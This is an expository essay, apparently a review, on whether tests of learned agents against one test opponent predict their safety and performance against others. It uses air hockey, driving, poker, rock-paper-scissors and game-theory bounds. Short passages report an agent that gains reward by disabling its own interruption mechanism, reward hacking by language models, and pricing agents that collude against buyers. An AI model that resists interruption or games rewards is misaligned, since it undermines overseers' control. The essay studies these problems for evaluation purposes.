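# Whether safety tests against one kind of opponent predict how a learned agent behaves against another

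## What a test opponent is and why the choice matters

Many AI systems learn to act among other decision-makers. A driving program shares the road with other drivers, a pricing program competes with other sellers, and a game-playing program faces an opponent trying to beat it. To test such a system before release, developers need something to act as the other drivers, sellers or players. This test opponent is often a simple program that follows fixed rules or acts at random. In use, the system instead meets people, other learning systems, or copies of itself. A good test result only sometimes carries over to these opponents.

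An experiment with robot air hockey is a clear example of failure. Orsula (2024), in *Learning to Play Air Hockey with Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built players for a competition in which two simulated robot arms face each other across a table for 15 minutes. Each player is an agent, a program that observes its surroundings and acts on them. The rule it uses to choose actions is called its policy, which here is a neural network. Fifty times a second, the network receives the positions of the puck and the mallets and returns a target for the agent's own mallet. Orsula trained the policy with reinforcement learning, a method that lets the agent play, gives it a number (the reward) after certain events, and adjusts the policy to increase the reward. In the default version, the agent gained two thirds of a point for scoring a goal, lost a full point for conceding one, and lost a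 third of a point for leaving the puck too long on its own side.

For practice, the organisers supplied a baseline agent, which *A Retrospective on the Robot Air Hockey Challenge* (Liu, Günster and colleagues, 2024) describes as a combination of planning and optimisation. Orsula trained one agent only against this baseline. Another agent had the same settings but learned by self-play against a pool of at most 25 opponents. The pool started with the baseline and gained a frozen copy of the learner every 1,000 episodes. The opponent for each episode was drawn at random from the pool.

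In 20 matches against the baseline, the agent trained only against the baseline won by an average score of 14.5 to 0.1, while the self-play agent won by only 6.1 to 0.2. But when Orsula let the two agents play each other, the self-play agent won by 14.3 to 0.7. Anyone choosing between them based on the baseline matches would have picked the agent that lost.

Practising on varied sequences of play did not prepare the agent for unfamiliar opponents. Orsula had hoped it might, because the learning algorithm builds an internal model of the game and generates its own practice sequences from that model. However, the comparison rests on only one agent of each kind. Self-play also did not produce an unbeatable agent, since Orsula's entry came second of seven in the tournament and lost repeatedly to the stronger teams.

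### The range of opponents

An opponent need not be an enemy. The term covers any other decision-maker whose actions affect the outcome, so a teammate counts, and so does the driver in the next lane. Testers choose from roughly this range:

| Opponent | What it does |
|---|---|
| Random | Picks actions by chance, whatever the agent does |
| Scripted | Follows rules that a person wrote by hand |
| Frozen | Applies a learned policy that no longer changes |
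| Copy of the agent | Applies the agent's own policy, in its current or a past version |
| Learning | Changes its behaviour in response to the agent, between games or within one |
| Adversarial | Applies a policy that somebody trained only to make this particular agent fail |
| Human | Brings a person's habits, skill and ability to adapt |

Driving researchers can also use log replay, in which the other cars repeat recorded journeys by human drivers. These cars move as the human drivers did, but they do not react to the tested car.

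Scripted opponents usually react to what the agents do, but they cannot change their own rules when they keep losing. *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Byeon and colleagues, 2026) uses a combat simulator whose scripted armies follow fixed rules but move and attack differently depending on where the agents' units stand.

Testers have good reasons to use simple opponents. One is that the games run quickly. *MARL-BattleGrounds* (Hawili, Altmann and colleagues, 2026) introduced a team combat game in which nine programs played 7,200 games against each other in 8.2 minutes on a single graphics card. A full game with a human took about an hour, and the paper reports six such games. Simple opponents also make a test easy to repeat. *CivBench* (2026), which measures how language models play the strategy game Civilization VI, uses the game's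 built-in AI and fixes the maps and random seeds, though the result still depends on the version of the game. A built-in opponent also gives everyone the same basis for comparison, and *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a match against one as a straightforward measure of a policy's performance.

Random opponents serve mostly as a minimum standard. In *RuleSmith* (2026), a work on balancing the rules of games, two language models of different sizes each won 100% of their games against an opponent that chose legal moves at random. Both models therefore play better than chance, but the test cannot show which plays better because both got the highest possible score. The minimum standard can be very low. In the Minecraft team contests of *PillagerBench* (2025), a random player won almost nothing except against an opponent that stood still.

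A learning agent can find the weaknesses in a scripted opponent. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *StarCraft+* that built-in bots carry their designers' blind spots, that training pushes agents to exploit them, and that the agents then usually do poorly against opponents with other rules. Scripted traffic is also narrow. Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025) point out in *nuPlan-R* that the standard script for simulated cars takes little compute but reacts only to the vehicle ahead, so the simulated drivers all behave much alike.

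A good record against scripts can hide serious weaknesses. In the combat game, the strongest learned team of Hawili and colleagues won 579 of 600 games against three scripted opponents, two of which it had trained against. It then lost all three of its games against a human expert, the closest by 20 points to 8. The expert had designed the game and had unlimited time for each move, so the result is weak evidence of how the team would do against ordinary players.

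A scripted opponent can be a harder test than a learned one. Hawili and colleagues cite a football simulator in which an agent trained against a frozen earlier agent, beat it, and then played poorly against the built-in bot. They object to relying on any single fixed opponent, and the obvious remedy is to use many. In *SocialGym*, He, Zhou and Sap (2026) compared ten language models on 22 social games and had every model play all the others, because a model's score depends on whom it plays. This makes the comparison fairer, but each rating still reflects play against those particular models. A developer who expects different opponents in use still has to find out whether the rating holds against them.

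### A finished policy and a policy in training

Opponents matter both while an agent is learning and after it has finished. Evidence about the two stages is easy to mix up.

A trained policy stays the same when it faces a new opponent, but its behaviour may change a great deal, because the policy maps observations to actions and a new opponent produces new observations. A player that has only faced one style of attack may not have learned a useful response to another. For example, the baseline specialist fell from 14.5 points a match to 0.7 when the same network played a different opponent.

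The gap between Orsula's two agents has another cause. They learned different policies because they faced different opponents during training. A developer can use that finding to train a better agent, but it does not show whether a test of an existing agent is sound.

Kim and colleagues trained agents with two standard learning methods. The agents won nearly every game against the simulator's default enemy, but their performance collapsed when the researchers changed the enemy's strategy. The researchers then varied the training conditions, including the enemy's strategy. The resulting agents won about 60% of their games under conditions they had trained on and roughly 20% under conditions they had not. Even with the varied training, a test on familiar conditions would have overstated the win rate on new ones by a factor of about three.

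Self-play raises a similar worry, since cars that train only with copies of themselves may settle on conventions that other drivers don't share. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) checks for this with log replay and with cross-play, which pairs policies from separate training runs. The gains from its training method persisted in both tests, so results do sometimes carry over from one kind of opponent to another.

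Some agents go on learning after release. For them the two matters merge, because the opponents in use are also training opponents.

### What it means for a test to predict

In the strongest sense of "predict", a test against one kind of opponent gives the right failure rate against another. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, trained a driving policy purely by self-play. It collided in 1.0% of cases when copies of itself drove the other cars, and in 2.7% when those cars replayed human driving. Part of the increase is an artefact, because a replayed car cannot brake to avoid the tested car and may hit it from behind, but the policy was at fault in 2.1% of cases. The test with copies would therefore have underestimated the collision rate with replayed drivers by half or more.

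Testers probably cannot correct for such gaps with a fixed factor, since even the direction varies. In *CoPark*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured more collisions for a parking policy among replayed cars (6.0%) than among scripted ones (4.1%). Peng and colleagues tested a different driving program in ordinary traffic and measured fewer collisions among replayed cars (1.53%) than among scripted ones (2.33%).

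Often a developer doesn't need the exact rate. To choose between two agents, a developer only needs a test that ranks them correctly, which a test can do even if all its numbers are wrong. The baseline test in air hockey failed to do even this. Results from the wider competition were mixed. According to Liu and colleagues, the same team won both the qualifying stage, where the only opponent moved in a fixed pattern, and the tournament among entrants. The order of the other teams changed, and the team that placed third in qualifying among those cleared for deployment came sixth of seven in the tournament. But the qualifying stage tested separate skills and the tournament tested whole matches, so the opponents were not the only difference.

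A test can also succeed by revealing the right kinds of behaviour, even if it doesn't measure how often they occur. In Hawili and colleagues, the learned team played far too few games against the human expert to give a reliable win rate. But the games showed that the team's mage used its damage-boosting ability 16 times, never with an enemy in reach, a weakness that a win rate would not have identified.

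In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues check forecasts about OpenAI's language models in all these respects. After a release, they ask whether their list missed any important type of misbehaviour, whether the known types became more or less common as forecast, and how close the forecast rates were. Success in one respect does not guarantee success in another. When the frequency of a type of forbidden content changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, the forecasts got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases, but for a different type of misbehaviour the forecast rate was 21 times too low. The method replays recorded user messages to the new model, much as log replay does with traffic, so the simulated user cannot adapt to what the model writes.

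### Safety measures and scores

Testers also have to decide what to measure. An agent learns from its reward, and a test often reports something close to that reward, such as games won, but a safety measure may be a different quantity. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of miniature worlds, each with a reward that the agent observes and a performance function that it does not. In one of them, the agent must cross a tile where it has a 50% chance of being interrupted and stopped for good. It can disable the interruption by pressing a button off the direct path. Pressing the button brings more reward, but the designers want the agent to leave it alone, and the performance function reflects that.

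The air hockey organisers, Liu and colleagues, also scored playing success and penalties separately. They gave penalty points whenever an arm left the permitted area, exceeded its joint limits or took too long to compute. One team had the third-highest success score in the qualifying stage, but its 920 penalty points exceeded the limit of 500 for a deployable entry, so it ranked below teams that played worse.

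A change of opponent can affect the score and the safety measure differently. Wei and colleagues tested the same finished parking policy among three sorts of neighbouring cars:

| Other cars | Successful parking | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted, braking for the agent | 84.7% | 4.1% |
| Replayed human drivers | 79.7% | 6.0% |
| Copies of the agent | 80.4% | 3.6% |

Replayed drivers worsened both the success rate and the collision rate. Copies cut the success rate by about four points because they compete for space in the aisles, but they also give way, and collisions did not rise. The apparent fall in the collision rate from 4.1% to 3.6% is within the spread between training runs. A tester who looked only at the success rate would have judged copies and replayed drivers about equally difficult, and would have missed that only replayed drivers increased collisions.

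Which of two policies looks safer can even depend on whether all collisions count or only at-fault ones. Cornelisse and colleagues trained another version of their driving policy using ten minutes of human driving data. Among copies of itself, it collided exactly as often as the policy trained without human data. Among replayed human drivers, it had more collisions (3.9% against 2.7%) but fewer at-fault collisions (1.4% against 2.1%).

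Several kinds of work provide evidence on how far such measures carry over from one opponent to another. Game theory supplies limits and definitions. A best response is the policy that scores highest against a given opponent, and exploitability is how much an agent loses against a best response, compared with equilibrium play. Experimenters vary the opponents during training, sometimes through league training, which uses a large mixed pool. They also test finished agents against new opponents or train an opponent to beat them. Researchers study the same question in simulated markets, where pricing programs may learn to keep prices high together at buyers' expense, and in language models' conversations and negotiations. Records of deployed systems involve the real opponents, but researchers can't change the opponent there while keeping everything else the same.

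## What theory allows one to infer from one opponent to another

Let C(π, o) be a safety measure for a finished policy π against an opponent o, such as the share of journeys that end in a collision. Higher values are worse. A test estimates the average of C over the test opponents, but a developer wants to know the average over the opponents that the policy will meet in deployment. The policy and the measure are the same in both averages, so the averages can differ only if the opponents are different or appear with different frequencies.

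An opponent that learns also counts as a single o here, because its way of learning is part of its description. C then has to cover a series of games, since the last games may go very differently from the first.

### How far the two averages can differ

Statisticians measure the difference between two populations with the total variation distance. If an opponent o makes up a share P(o) of the test and a share Q(o) of deployment, the distance is half the sum of the differences:

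TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(o) − Q(o)|

It is 0 when the two populations have the same make-up and 1 when they have no opponent in common. In between, it is the share of the test opponents that one would have to replace to arrive at the deployment opponents. Each replacement can change C by no more than its range R, the gap between its highest and lowest possible values. It follows that

|average in use − average in test| ≤ R × TV(P, Q)

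Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, prove this inequality for language-model agents that rewrite their own prompts and tools. They apply it to the difference between evaluation tasks and tasks in use, and the same proof applies to a difference between opponents.

Take a policy that fails in 1% of its test games. Suppose that 90% of the deployment opponents come from the same mix as the test opponents and that the other 10% are new. The policy might fail in none of its games with the new opponents, or in all of them. If x is its failure rate with them, the true rate is

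0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × x

which lies between 0.9% and 10.9%. (The general inequality gives a slightly wider interval, 0% to 11%, because it makes no use of the fact that the familiar opponents still cause failures at the old rate.)

More test games of the same kind do not narrow this interval. Ten million of them would measure the 1% very precisely but provide no evidence about x. Even rough evidence about the new opponents is more useful. For example, to show that the total is under 2%, a developer only has to establish that the policy fails in fewer than 11% of its games with them.

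The ranking of policies can change for the same reason. If one policy fails in 1% of test games and another in 3%, their order can reverse when 10% of opponents are new. With that share, the order is certain to hold only if the test rates differ by more than about 11 percentage points.

The number of different opponents in the test matters too. Suppose one opponent in ten makes the policy fail, and the tester picks opponents at random. If the tester picks three, there is a 73% chance that none of them makes the policy fail, however many games each one plays. The tester needs 29 opponents for a 95% chance of including at least one that does.

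Nobody has a complete list of the opponents an agent will meet in deployment, so the distance is hard to know. Cai and colleagues estimate this distance for tasks by sorting them into a fixed set of types and counting how often each type occurs in evaluation and in use. A tester of driving programs could count cautious and aggressive drivers in the same way. The counts help only if the agent does about equally well with all members of a type, which counting cannot confirm.

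The opponents an agent meets in deployment may also depend on its policy. For example, a game bot with a known weakness attracts players who want to exploit it. Cai and colleagues study the equivalent problem for tasks that change in response to a new agent. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a measured improvement can be wrong by as much as the distance between the old tasks and the new ones. A guarantee before release therefore requires a known limit on that distance.

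If a new opponent plays much like one from the test, the difference between the agent's failure rates against them can be bounded. Suppose that in every situation the two opponents' move probabilities differ by a total variation distance of at most δ. Over T moves, the failure rates can then differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)^T, which is the largest possible chance that the games diverge at some point. *Model-based Multi-agent Policy Optimization with Adaptive Opponent-wise Rollouts* (2021) derives bounds of this type for the situations an agent visits and the rewards it collects. Such bounds weaken quickly as games get longer. Over 100 moves, the failure rates can differ by 9.5 percentage points if δ is 0.1%, and by 63 points if δ is 1%. One of Orsula's air hockey matches has 45,000 steps, so even a δ of 0.01% leaves almost any failure rate possible.

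### An opponent that learns: rock-paper-scissors

These inequalities limit how far a policy's score can fall against a new opponent, but they do not identify which policies' scores will fall. Rock-paper-scissors is simple enough to work out in full. The winner of a round gains one point, the loser loses one, and a draw scores zero. The test opponent is a script that plays rock 50% of the time, paper 25% and scissors 25%. The table gives the average score per round of four policies against this script, against a random opponent that plays each move equally often, and against an opponent that has learned the policy's habits.

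| Policy | Script | Random opponent | Opponent that has learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always paper | +0.25 | 0 | −1 |
| Always rock | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Always scissors | −0.25 | 0 | −1 |
| Each move one third of the time | 0 | 0 | 0 |

"Always paper" wins half its rounds against the script and loses a quarter, the best result of any policy in this test. An opponent that counts the agent's moves will soon play only scissors, and the same policy then loses every round. Its average score drops by 1.25 points, which is close to the most the inequality allows. Scores run from −1 to +1, so R is 2, and the distance between the script's moves and constant scissors is 0.75, which gives a limit of 1.5.

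In rock-paper-scissors, every policy earns 0 on average against the random opponent, because it wins, draws and loses equally often whatever it plays. A tester who used only this opponent could not tell the policies apart. The random opponent plays perfectly, since nobody can beat it on average, but it is useless as a test because it never takes advantage of a mistake.

An opponent's reaction can also help the agent. *Modeling Friends and Foes* (Ortega and Legg, 2018) describes a guessing game in which the environment hides a reward behind one of two arms and the agent pulls one. One player flips a coin each time, and another pulls each arm 500 times in a fixed order. If the environment ignores the player's strategy, both find the reward about half the time, so a test against an unresponsive opponent would rate them as equal. Ortega and Legg then let the environment shift its choices in response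 to the strategy, with a parameter that sets the direction and strength of the shift. By their formula, the predictable player's success rises to about 72% in a mildly friendly environment and falls to 28% or 13% in hostile ones, while the coin-flipper's stays at 50%.

### Situations that a test never reaches

The opponent also determines which situations arise. Suppose a policy has a serious fault in only one position, which arises only if the opponent gives ten exact replies in a row, each out of five options. A random opponent gives all ten with probability 1 in 5^10, or about once in 9.8 million games. After a million games, a tester would have roughly a 10% chance of having seen the fault. Playing 9.8 million games would take nearly eight days at the speed Hawili and colleagues reached when running their combat game on one graphics card. An opponent trying to reach the position can do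 so in every game.

A scripted opponent can do even worse than chance here. If its rules call for a different reply at just one of the ten steps, the position never occurs, however many games are played. A long record without failures therefore mainly covers the positions that the test opponent leads into.

*When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?* (2022) establishes a related limit on learning from recorded games. Records that cover one good strategy are enough for an agent acting alone, but with two competing players, records of a single pair of strategies are not enough, even if both players are perfect. The data must also cover games in which either player departs from its strategy while the other keeps to it, because only those games show whether departing would have improved that player's result. Test records have the same gap if the test opponent never departs from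 its strategy.

### Best response, exploitability and the minimax guarantee

Game theory offers a way to reason about all opponents at once, at least for the score. Let u(π, o) be the agent's average score, in a game where two players compete and one player's gain is always the other's loss. Such a game is called zero-sum. The opponent's best response to π is the o that makes u(π, o) as small as possible. The best score that any policy can guarantee itself is the value of the game:

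V = max over π of ( min over o of u(π, o) )

This gives a formula for exploitability:

exploitability(π) = V − min over o of u(π, o)

In rock-paper-scissors, V is 0. "Always paper" has an exploitability of 1, and the even mixture has an exploitability of 0. The script has an exploitability of 0.25 because its best opponent, "always paper", wins 0.25 on average against it.

John von Neumann's minimax theorem, proved in 1928, shows that in two-player zero-sum games the result is still V if the opponent must commit first and the agent can choose in reply. It implies that the policies that guarantee V are also the ones played in a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. An equilibrium policy earns at least V on average against a random player, a script, a learner or a copy of itself. A policy with exploitability ε earns at least V − ε on average.

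In games where one side's gain is the other's loss, a guarantee against the strongest opponent also holds against every other opponent, whoever they are. The opponent that does best for itself is also the worst one for the agent, so a policy that does well against that opponent will do at least as well, on average, against any other.

An agent's match results can understate its exploitability. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) used a standard reinforcement learning method to train an agent on Leduc poker, a miniature game with six cards. A nearly perfect player won 0.72 points a game against the agent, but a best response would have won about 2.39, so the match showed only about 30% of its exploitability. The agent was slightly more exploitable than a player that picked its moves at random.

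Exploitability also has drawbacks. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play is exactly as exploitable as a program that always resigns, since a best response beats both every time. Exploitability is also infeasible to compute exactly for big games. Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has around 10^160 decision points, so researchers estimate exploitability by training an opponent, which a later section covers.

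### More players and shared interests

The guarantee no longer holds when the players' interests partly coincide. MacQueen and Wright (2023), in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, give a game in which two players each choose a or b, and both earn 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. Choosing which side of the road to drive on is a similar problem. An agent that learned a by playing with copies of itself gets a perfect score in every test with those copies. If it meets an agent from another training run that settled on b, both earn 0, because each learned a strategy from a different equilibrium.

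With three players, the guarantee can fail even if the scores always add up to zero. *Securing Equal Share* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses an example in which three players each choose 0 or 1. If all agree, everyone scores 0. Otherwise the two in the majority get half a point each and the odd one out loses a point. Everyone playing 0 is an equilibrium, and so is everyone playing 1, but an agent that plays 0 against two opponents that play 1 loses a point every round. Even if the agent randomises, two opponents can hold its average score to −0.5 or less by both playing a move that it chooses at most half the time.

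The two kinds of failure are closely related. *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* (2018) notes that one can turn any two-player game into a three-player zero-sum game by adding a third player who makes no decisions and receives minus the sum of the other two players' scores. This leaves the coordination problem between the first two players unchanged.

A third player can also keep a test from revealing a weakness. MacQueen and Wright describe a game in which player 0 may relax or defend, while players 1 and 2 may each attack player 0 or each other. If players 1 and 2 attack each other, player 0 loses nothing by relaxing, and no player gains by changing strategy alone. If both attack player 0 while it relaxes, it loses twice the value of an attack. Defending avoids any loss in both cases. But a test in which players 1 and 2 attack each other gives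 relaxing and defending the same score, so the developer has no reason to prefer defending.

In such games, low exploitability does not guarantee that an agent will do well with a different partner. In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) use a version of exploitability for any number of players, which is the average amount that each player could gain by switching to a best response. When two players have opposed interests, any amount that one could gain by switching is an amount that the other could lose. In the matching game, two copies that both play a have an exploitability of 0 because neither could gain by switching, yet each would lose everything with a partner that plays b.

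MacQueen and Wright therefore define a different quantity, vulnerability. It is the agent's score with its training partners minus its lowest score with any opponents from a chosen set S:

vulnerability(π, S) = u(π, training partners) − min over o in S of u(π, o)

The tester has to state which opponents are in S. S might include every possible opponent, or only policies that another self-play run could produce. In the matching game, the vulnerability is 1 if S contains an opponent that plays b.

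MacQueen and Wright prove a limit on vulnerability in many-player games that nearly break down into separate zero-sum contests between pairs of players, provided that each pair's strategies are close to an equilibrium of their own contest. Their experiments on Leduc poker suggest that self-play ends up in a region of the game with roughly this structure. That would help explain why self-play programs beat professionals at poker with several players, although no general guarantee covers them. Ge and colleagues show that an agent can secure its fair share of the total score if all its opponents use the same strategy and change it only slowly, but it has to observe and model them. Without either of those conditions on the opponents, there are games in which no policy can secure that share.

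### Cycles among players

Much everyday reasoning about tests relies on transitivity, the assumption that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. In a non-transitive game, C may beat A. Common rating systems cannot represent this. The Elo system used in chess, for example, gives each player one number and predicts results from the difference between two players' numbers. If "always rock", "always paper" and "always scissors" play each other equally often, each wins half its matches and they all get the same rating. Elo then predicts an even contest for every pair, although one side always wins.

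Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, prove that long cycles exist in many games. In their proof, each strategy identifies itself by a code in its opening moves, and the two players then win or lose on purpose according to any chosen table of results. Go leaves room for at least 1,000 bits of such signalling, so it contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. Nobody trying to win would play this way. Czarnecki and colleagues expect cycles mainly among middling players and hypothesise that they become rarer towards the top, where skill matters more and style less. A plot with strength as height and the amount of cycling as width resembles a spinning top.

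To test this, they built about 1,000 players for most of the games they studied, using search programs of different depths and including some that tried to lose. All the players played each other. The researchers then found the equilibrium mixture of the whole group, set aside the players in it as the top cluster, and repeated this with the rest. A large cluster means that many styles are needed to cover one level of strength. In games people play for enjoyment, such as Connect Four, the clusters were largest at middling strength and small at the top. In Blotto, a game that theorists use to study how to divide forces between battlefields, the clusters kept growing with strength.

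*Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) also reports the spinning-top shape in records of human games from two online chess servers, and *JiangJun* (2023) reports it in records of human games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess.

If the hypothesis holds for a game, results should carry over from one opponent to another better among very strong players than among middling ones. This prediction calls for caution because the evidence comes from two-player contests and mostly from search programs or people, and Czarnecki and colleagues warn that training algorithms may run into cycles that human players avoid. Beating good opponents also does not prove that a program is near the top. For example, Timbers and colleagues trained an opponent that reliably beat a strong Go program.

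Results against a baseline can fail to predict direct play even when the group of players is perfectly transitive. Orsula's air hockey agents did not form a cycle, but an agent with a larger margin against the baseline did not always beat one with a smaller margin when the two played each other.

### A guaranteed score is not a guaranteed safety level

The minimax argument is only about scores, so low exploitability places no limit on a safety measure that is something other than the score. For example, suppose that in rock-paper-scissors a machine breaks whenever both players choose rock, with no effect on the score. An agent that plays each move a third of the time has an exploitability of 0. The machine breaks in 11% of rounds against a random opponent, 17% against the script, and 33% against an opponent that always plays rock. Always playing rock doesn't lower that opponent's average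 score, which is 0 against this agent whatever it plays.

A search for the opponent that lowers the agent's score most would not necessarily find the one that breaks the most machines. To find that opponent, a tester has to maximize C(π, o) instead.

If designers subtract a large enough penalty from the score for each failure, a guarantee on the average score also limits how often the agent fails. Suppose the score is the winnings, which are at most 1 per round, minus 10 points for every failure. A policy that guarantees an average score of at least 0 against every opponent then fails in at most 10% of rounds, because more failures would bring the average below 0. With a penalty of only 1 point, the same guarantee would allow a failure in every round.

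Many safety problems do not suit a search over all opponents. A driver who is determined to cause a crash can usually cause one, so the worst possible collision rate is close to 100% for any car on the road. That rate does not help a developer choose between two driving policies.

### When the average is the better guide

If the deployment opponents come from the same population as the test opponents and do not adapt to the policy, the total variation distance is 0. The test average is then the right estimate, and the only remaining error is sampling error from the limited number of games and opponents. Planning for the worst case can lead to more failures in this situation. Suppose policy A fails in 1% of games against ordinary opponents and 50% against an opponent built to defeat it, while policy B fails in 5% of games against any opponent. A developer who chose by the worst case would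 pick B and get five times as many failures against ordinary opponents. A remains the better choice until about 8% of opponents are built to defeat it.

In poker, an equilibrium policy never loses on average, but it does little to profit from weak opponents. Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026), in *AlphaExploitem*, trained an agent that reads the record of earlier hands and adjusts to the opponent's habits. In Leduc poker it won 1.10 big blinds a hand (the big blind is the standard unit of betting) from the eight handwritten opponents in its training. When the researchers hid the record, its winnings fell to 0.54. The agent still came close to breaking even against an equilibrium player.

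The experiment also tested how well average winnings carry over to new opponents. Against twelve handwritten opponents it had never met, the agent won 1.16 big blinds a hand, almost the same as in training. In Kuhn poker, an even smaller game with three cards, its winnings fell from 0.38 to 0.10 when it moved to new opponents. Part of that drop occurred because the new opponents made fewer mistakes to exploit, since one of the seven played an equilibrium strategy. None of the handwritten opponents in either game adapted to the agent, so the experiment supports using averages only under conditions where theory already recommends them.

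Relying on opponents' habits can also make an agent easier to exploit. Li and colleagues used a language model to write game-playing programs, some of which guess an opponent's hidden cards from its actions. Adding the guessing component raised exploitability in Leduc poker from 0.91 to 1.21. They attribute the increase to an opponent's ability to mislead such a program through its actions.

A tester can report both kinds of result. In *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023) score each agent on both its average return against 43 programs from past tournaments and its exploitability. Several learning methods did well on average against the 43 programs but lost to the best of them.

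It is also possible to combine the two in one calculation. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) builds on a method called the restricted Nash response, which assumes that the opponent follows a known model with probability p and plays as it likes otherwise. For the rock-paper-scissors script, the answer changes in steps as p rises:

| Trust in the script (p) | Best policy | Score against the script | Worst possible score |
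|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2/3 | Each move one third of the time | 0 | 0 |
| Between 2/3 and 8/9 | Rock 1/3, paper 2/3 | +0.17 | −0.33 |
| Above 8/9 | Always paper | +0.25 | −1 |

A developer has to be nearly 90% sure of the script before the winner of the original test becomes the best choice. The same weighting works for a safety measure. In the earlier example, the upper limit of 10.9% comes from p = 0.9, a test rate of 1% and a worst case of 100%. If the developer can show that the worst plausible opponent makes the policy fail in at most 30% of games, the limit falls to 3.9%.

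## Experiments that change the opponent during training

When an agent learns from reward, its opponents partly determine which behaviors are rewarded and therefore which ones it keeps. Researchers can measure this effect by training the same kind of learner several times and changing only its opponents. The results also help testers guess, from an agent's training history, which new opponents it will handle badly.

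### A helper, an adversary and chance

*AI Safety Gridworlds* includes an environment called "friend or foe", in which only the opponent's intentions change. Leike and colleagues put an agent in a room with two boxes, one of which holds a reward. In the green room, a program called the friend predicts which box the agent will open and puts the reward there. In the red room, a program called the foe makes the same prediction but puts the reward in the box the agent is least likely to open. In the white room, the reward is placed at random.

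The friend and the foe both predict with a version of fictitious play, a method from 1951 that estimates a player's next move from how often the player has made each move so far. Their version gives more weight to recent choices. After every choice, the estimated probability that the agent will go left changes as follows:

new estimate = (1 − w) × old estimate + w × (1 if the agent went left, 0 if it went right)

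The weight w controls how quickly old choices lose their influence on the estimate. If w is ¼ and the estimate starts at 50%, four left turns in a row raise it to 63%, 72%, 79% and then 84%. By then the friend will put the reward on the left, and the foe will put it on the right.

The best policy therefore differs by room. With the friend, the agent should pick either box and stick to it, since a predictable agent is easy to help. With the foe, the agent should choose at random, because the foe can exploit any habit. The white room is a two-armed bandit, a standard learning problem named after slot machines, where the agent can do well by trying both boxes and keeping to the one that contains the reward more often.

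The ideal policy with the friend is the worst possible one with the foe, as in Ortega and Legg's guessing game. The gridworld agent has to learn its strategy, whereas the two players in that game had fixed ones.

Leike and colleagues trained two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, separately in each room. They ran each algorithm 20 times for a million steps and discarded the worst quarter of the runs. A2C learns a probability for each action, so it can settle on a random mixture of actions. It came close to the best possible result in all three rooms.

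Rainbow learns a value for each action and takes the one with the highest value, except for some random moves that help it explore. The share of random moves fell from 100% to 1% over the first 900,000 steps. Rainbow did well with the friend and, in most runs, in the white room. With the foe, it learned to walk straight up into the wall until a random move carried it left or right. This worked reasonably well at first, because the random moves made the agent hard to predict, but it worked poorly once they became rare. A test halfway through training would have made the finished agent look better than it was.

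*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) presented the gridworlds to four language models as text. In friend or foe, where the maximum is about 40 points, GPT-4.1-mini scored 22.3, Qwen3-235B-Instruct 27.7, GPT-5-mini 32.5 and Qwen3-235B-Thinking 38.4. The best model came close to the maximum without training in this environment. The prompt did not explain the goal or the reward, and the models had a history of only four steps.

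The models had not trained with a friend or foe, so these scores are evidence about habits they already had. Each score is also a single average, so it is unclear whether the weaker models lost points against the foe or elsewhere.

### Strategies that appear in stages

The friend and the foe update their predictions but always use the same method. When the opponent is also a reinforcement learner, every improvement by one side gives the other a new problem to solve.

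In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017), Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues set up contests of this kind between simulated bodies, some humanlike and some four-legged. In sumo, each agent tried to knock the other over or push it out of a ring. In a penalty shootout, one agent kicked and the other defended the goal. In a third contest, a runner tried to get past a blocker. The winner generally received 1,000 points and the loser lost 1,000. For the first 10–15% of training, the agents also received small rewards for basics such as standing and moving towards the goal.

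The agents developed moves that the reward did not specify. Blockers raised an arm to stop the runner, and runners eventually learned to duck under it. Kickers moved quickly left and right before shooting, and goalkeepers learned to follow these movements. In one sumo run, an agent learned to charge, and its opponent learned to step aside at the edge of the ring.

Several of these moves are useful only as replies to what an opponent does. Ducking helps against a blocker that raises its arm, and sidestepping helps against an opponent that charges. Agents trained against a fixed opponent without those habits would have had no reason to learn the replies. But Bansal and colleagues did not train any agents against a fixed opponent for comparison, so this conclusion is inferred from the game rather than measured.

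One comparison showed that a learning opponent is not enough by itself. When agents kept receiving small rewards for basic skills throughout training, the sumo agents learned only to stand and move towards the centre of the ring, and the goalkeeper learned to stay upright but not to defend. These agents also faced learning opponents, but they could earn rewards by doing something easier than winning.

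A further test placed a sumo agent alone in simulated wind. At the weakest force, it stayed up for an average of 372 steps, compared with 179 for an agent that had learned to walk without any opponent. At the strongest force, the averages were 123 and 95. The sumo agent had practised keeping its balance while an opponent pushed it, which the walking agent had not, so the comparison cannot show how much of the advantage came from having an opponent that learned.

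The best-known example of strategies appearing in stages is the hide-and-seek game in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019). One to three hiders and one to three seekers move around an arena with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. Agents can drag objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it. The hiders gain a point whenever all of them are out of sight and lose a point when a seeker can see any of them, and the seekers get the opposite. At the start of each game, the hiders have time to prepare while the seekers cannot move.

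Both sides learned through self-play, and new strategies appeared in this order:

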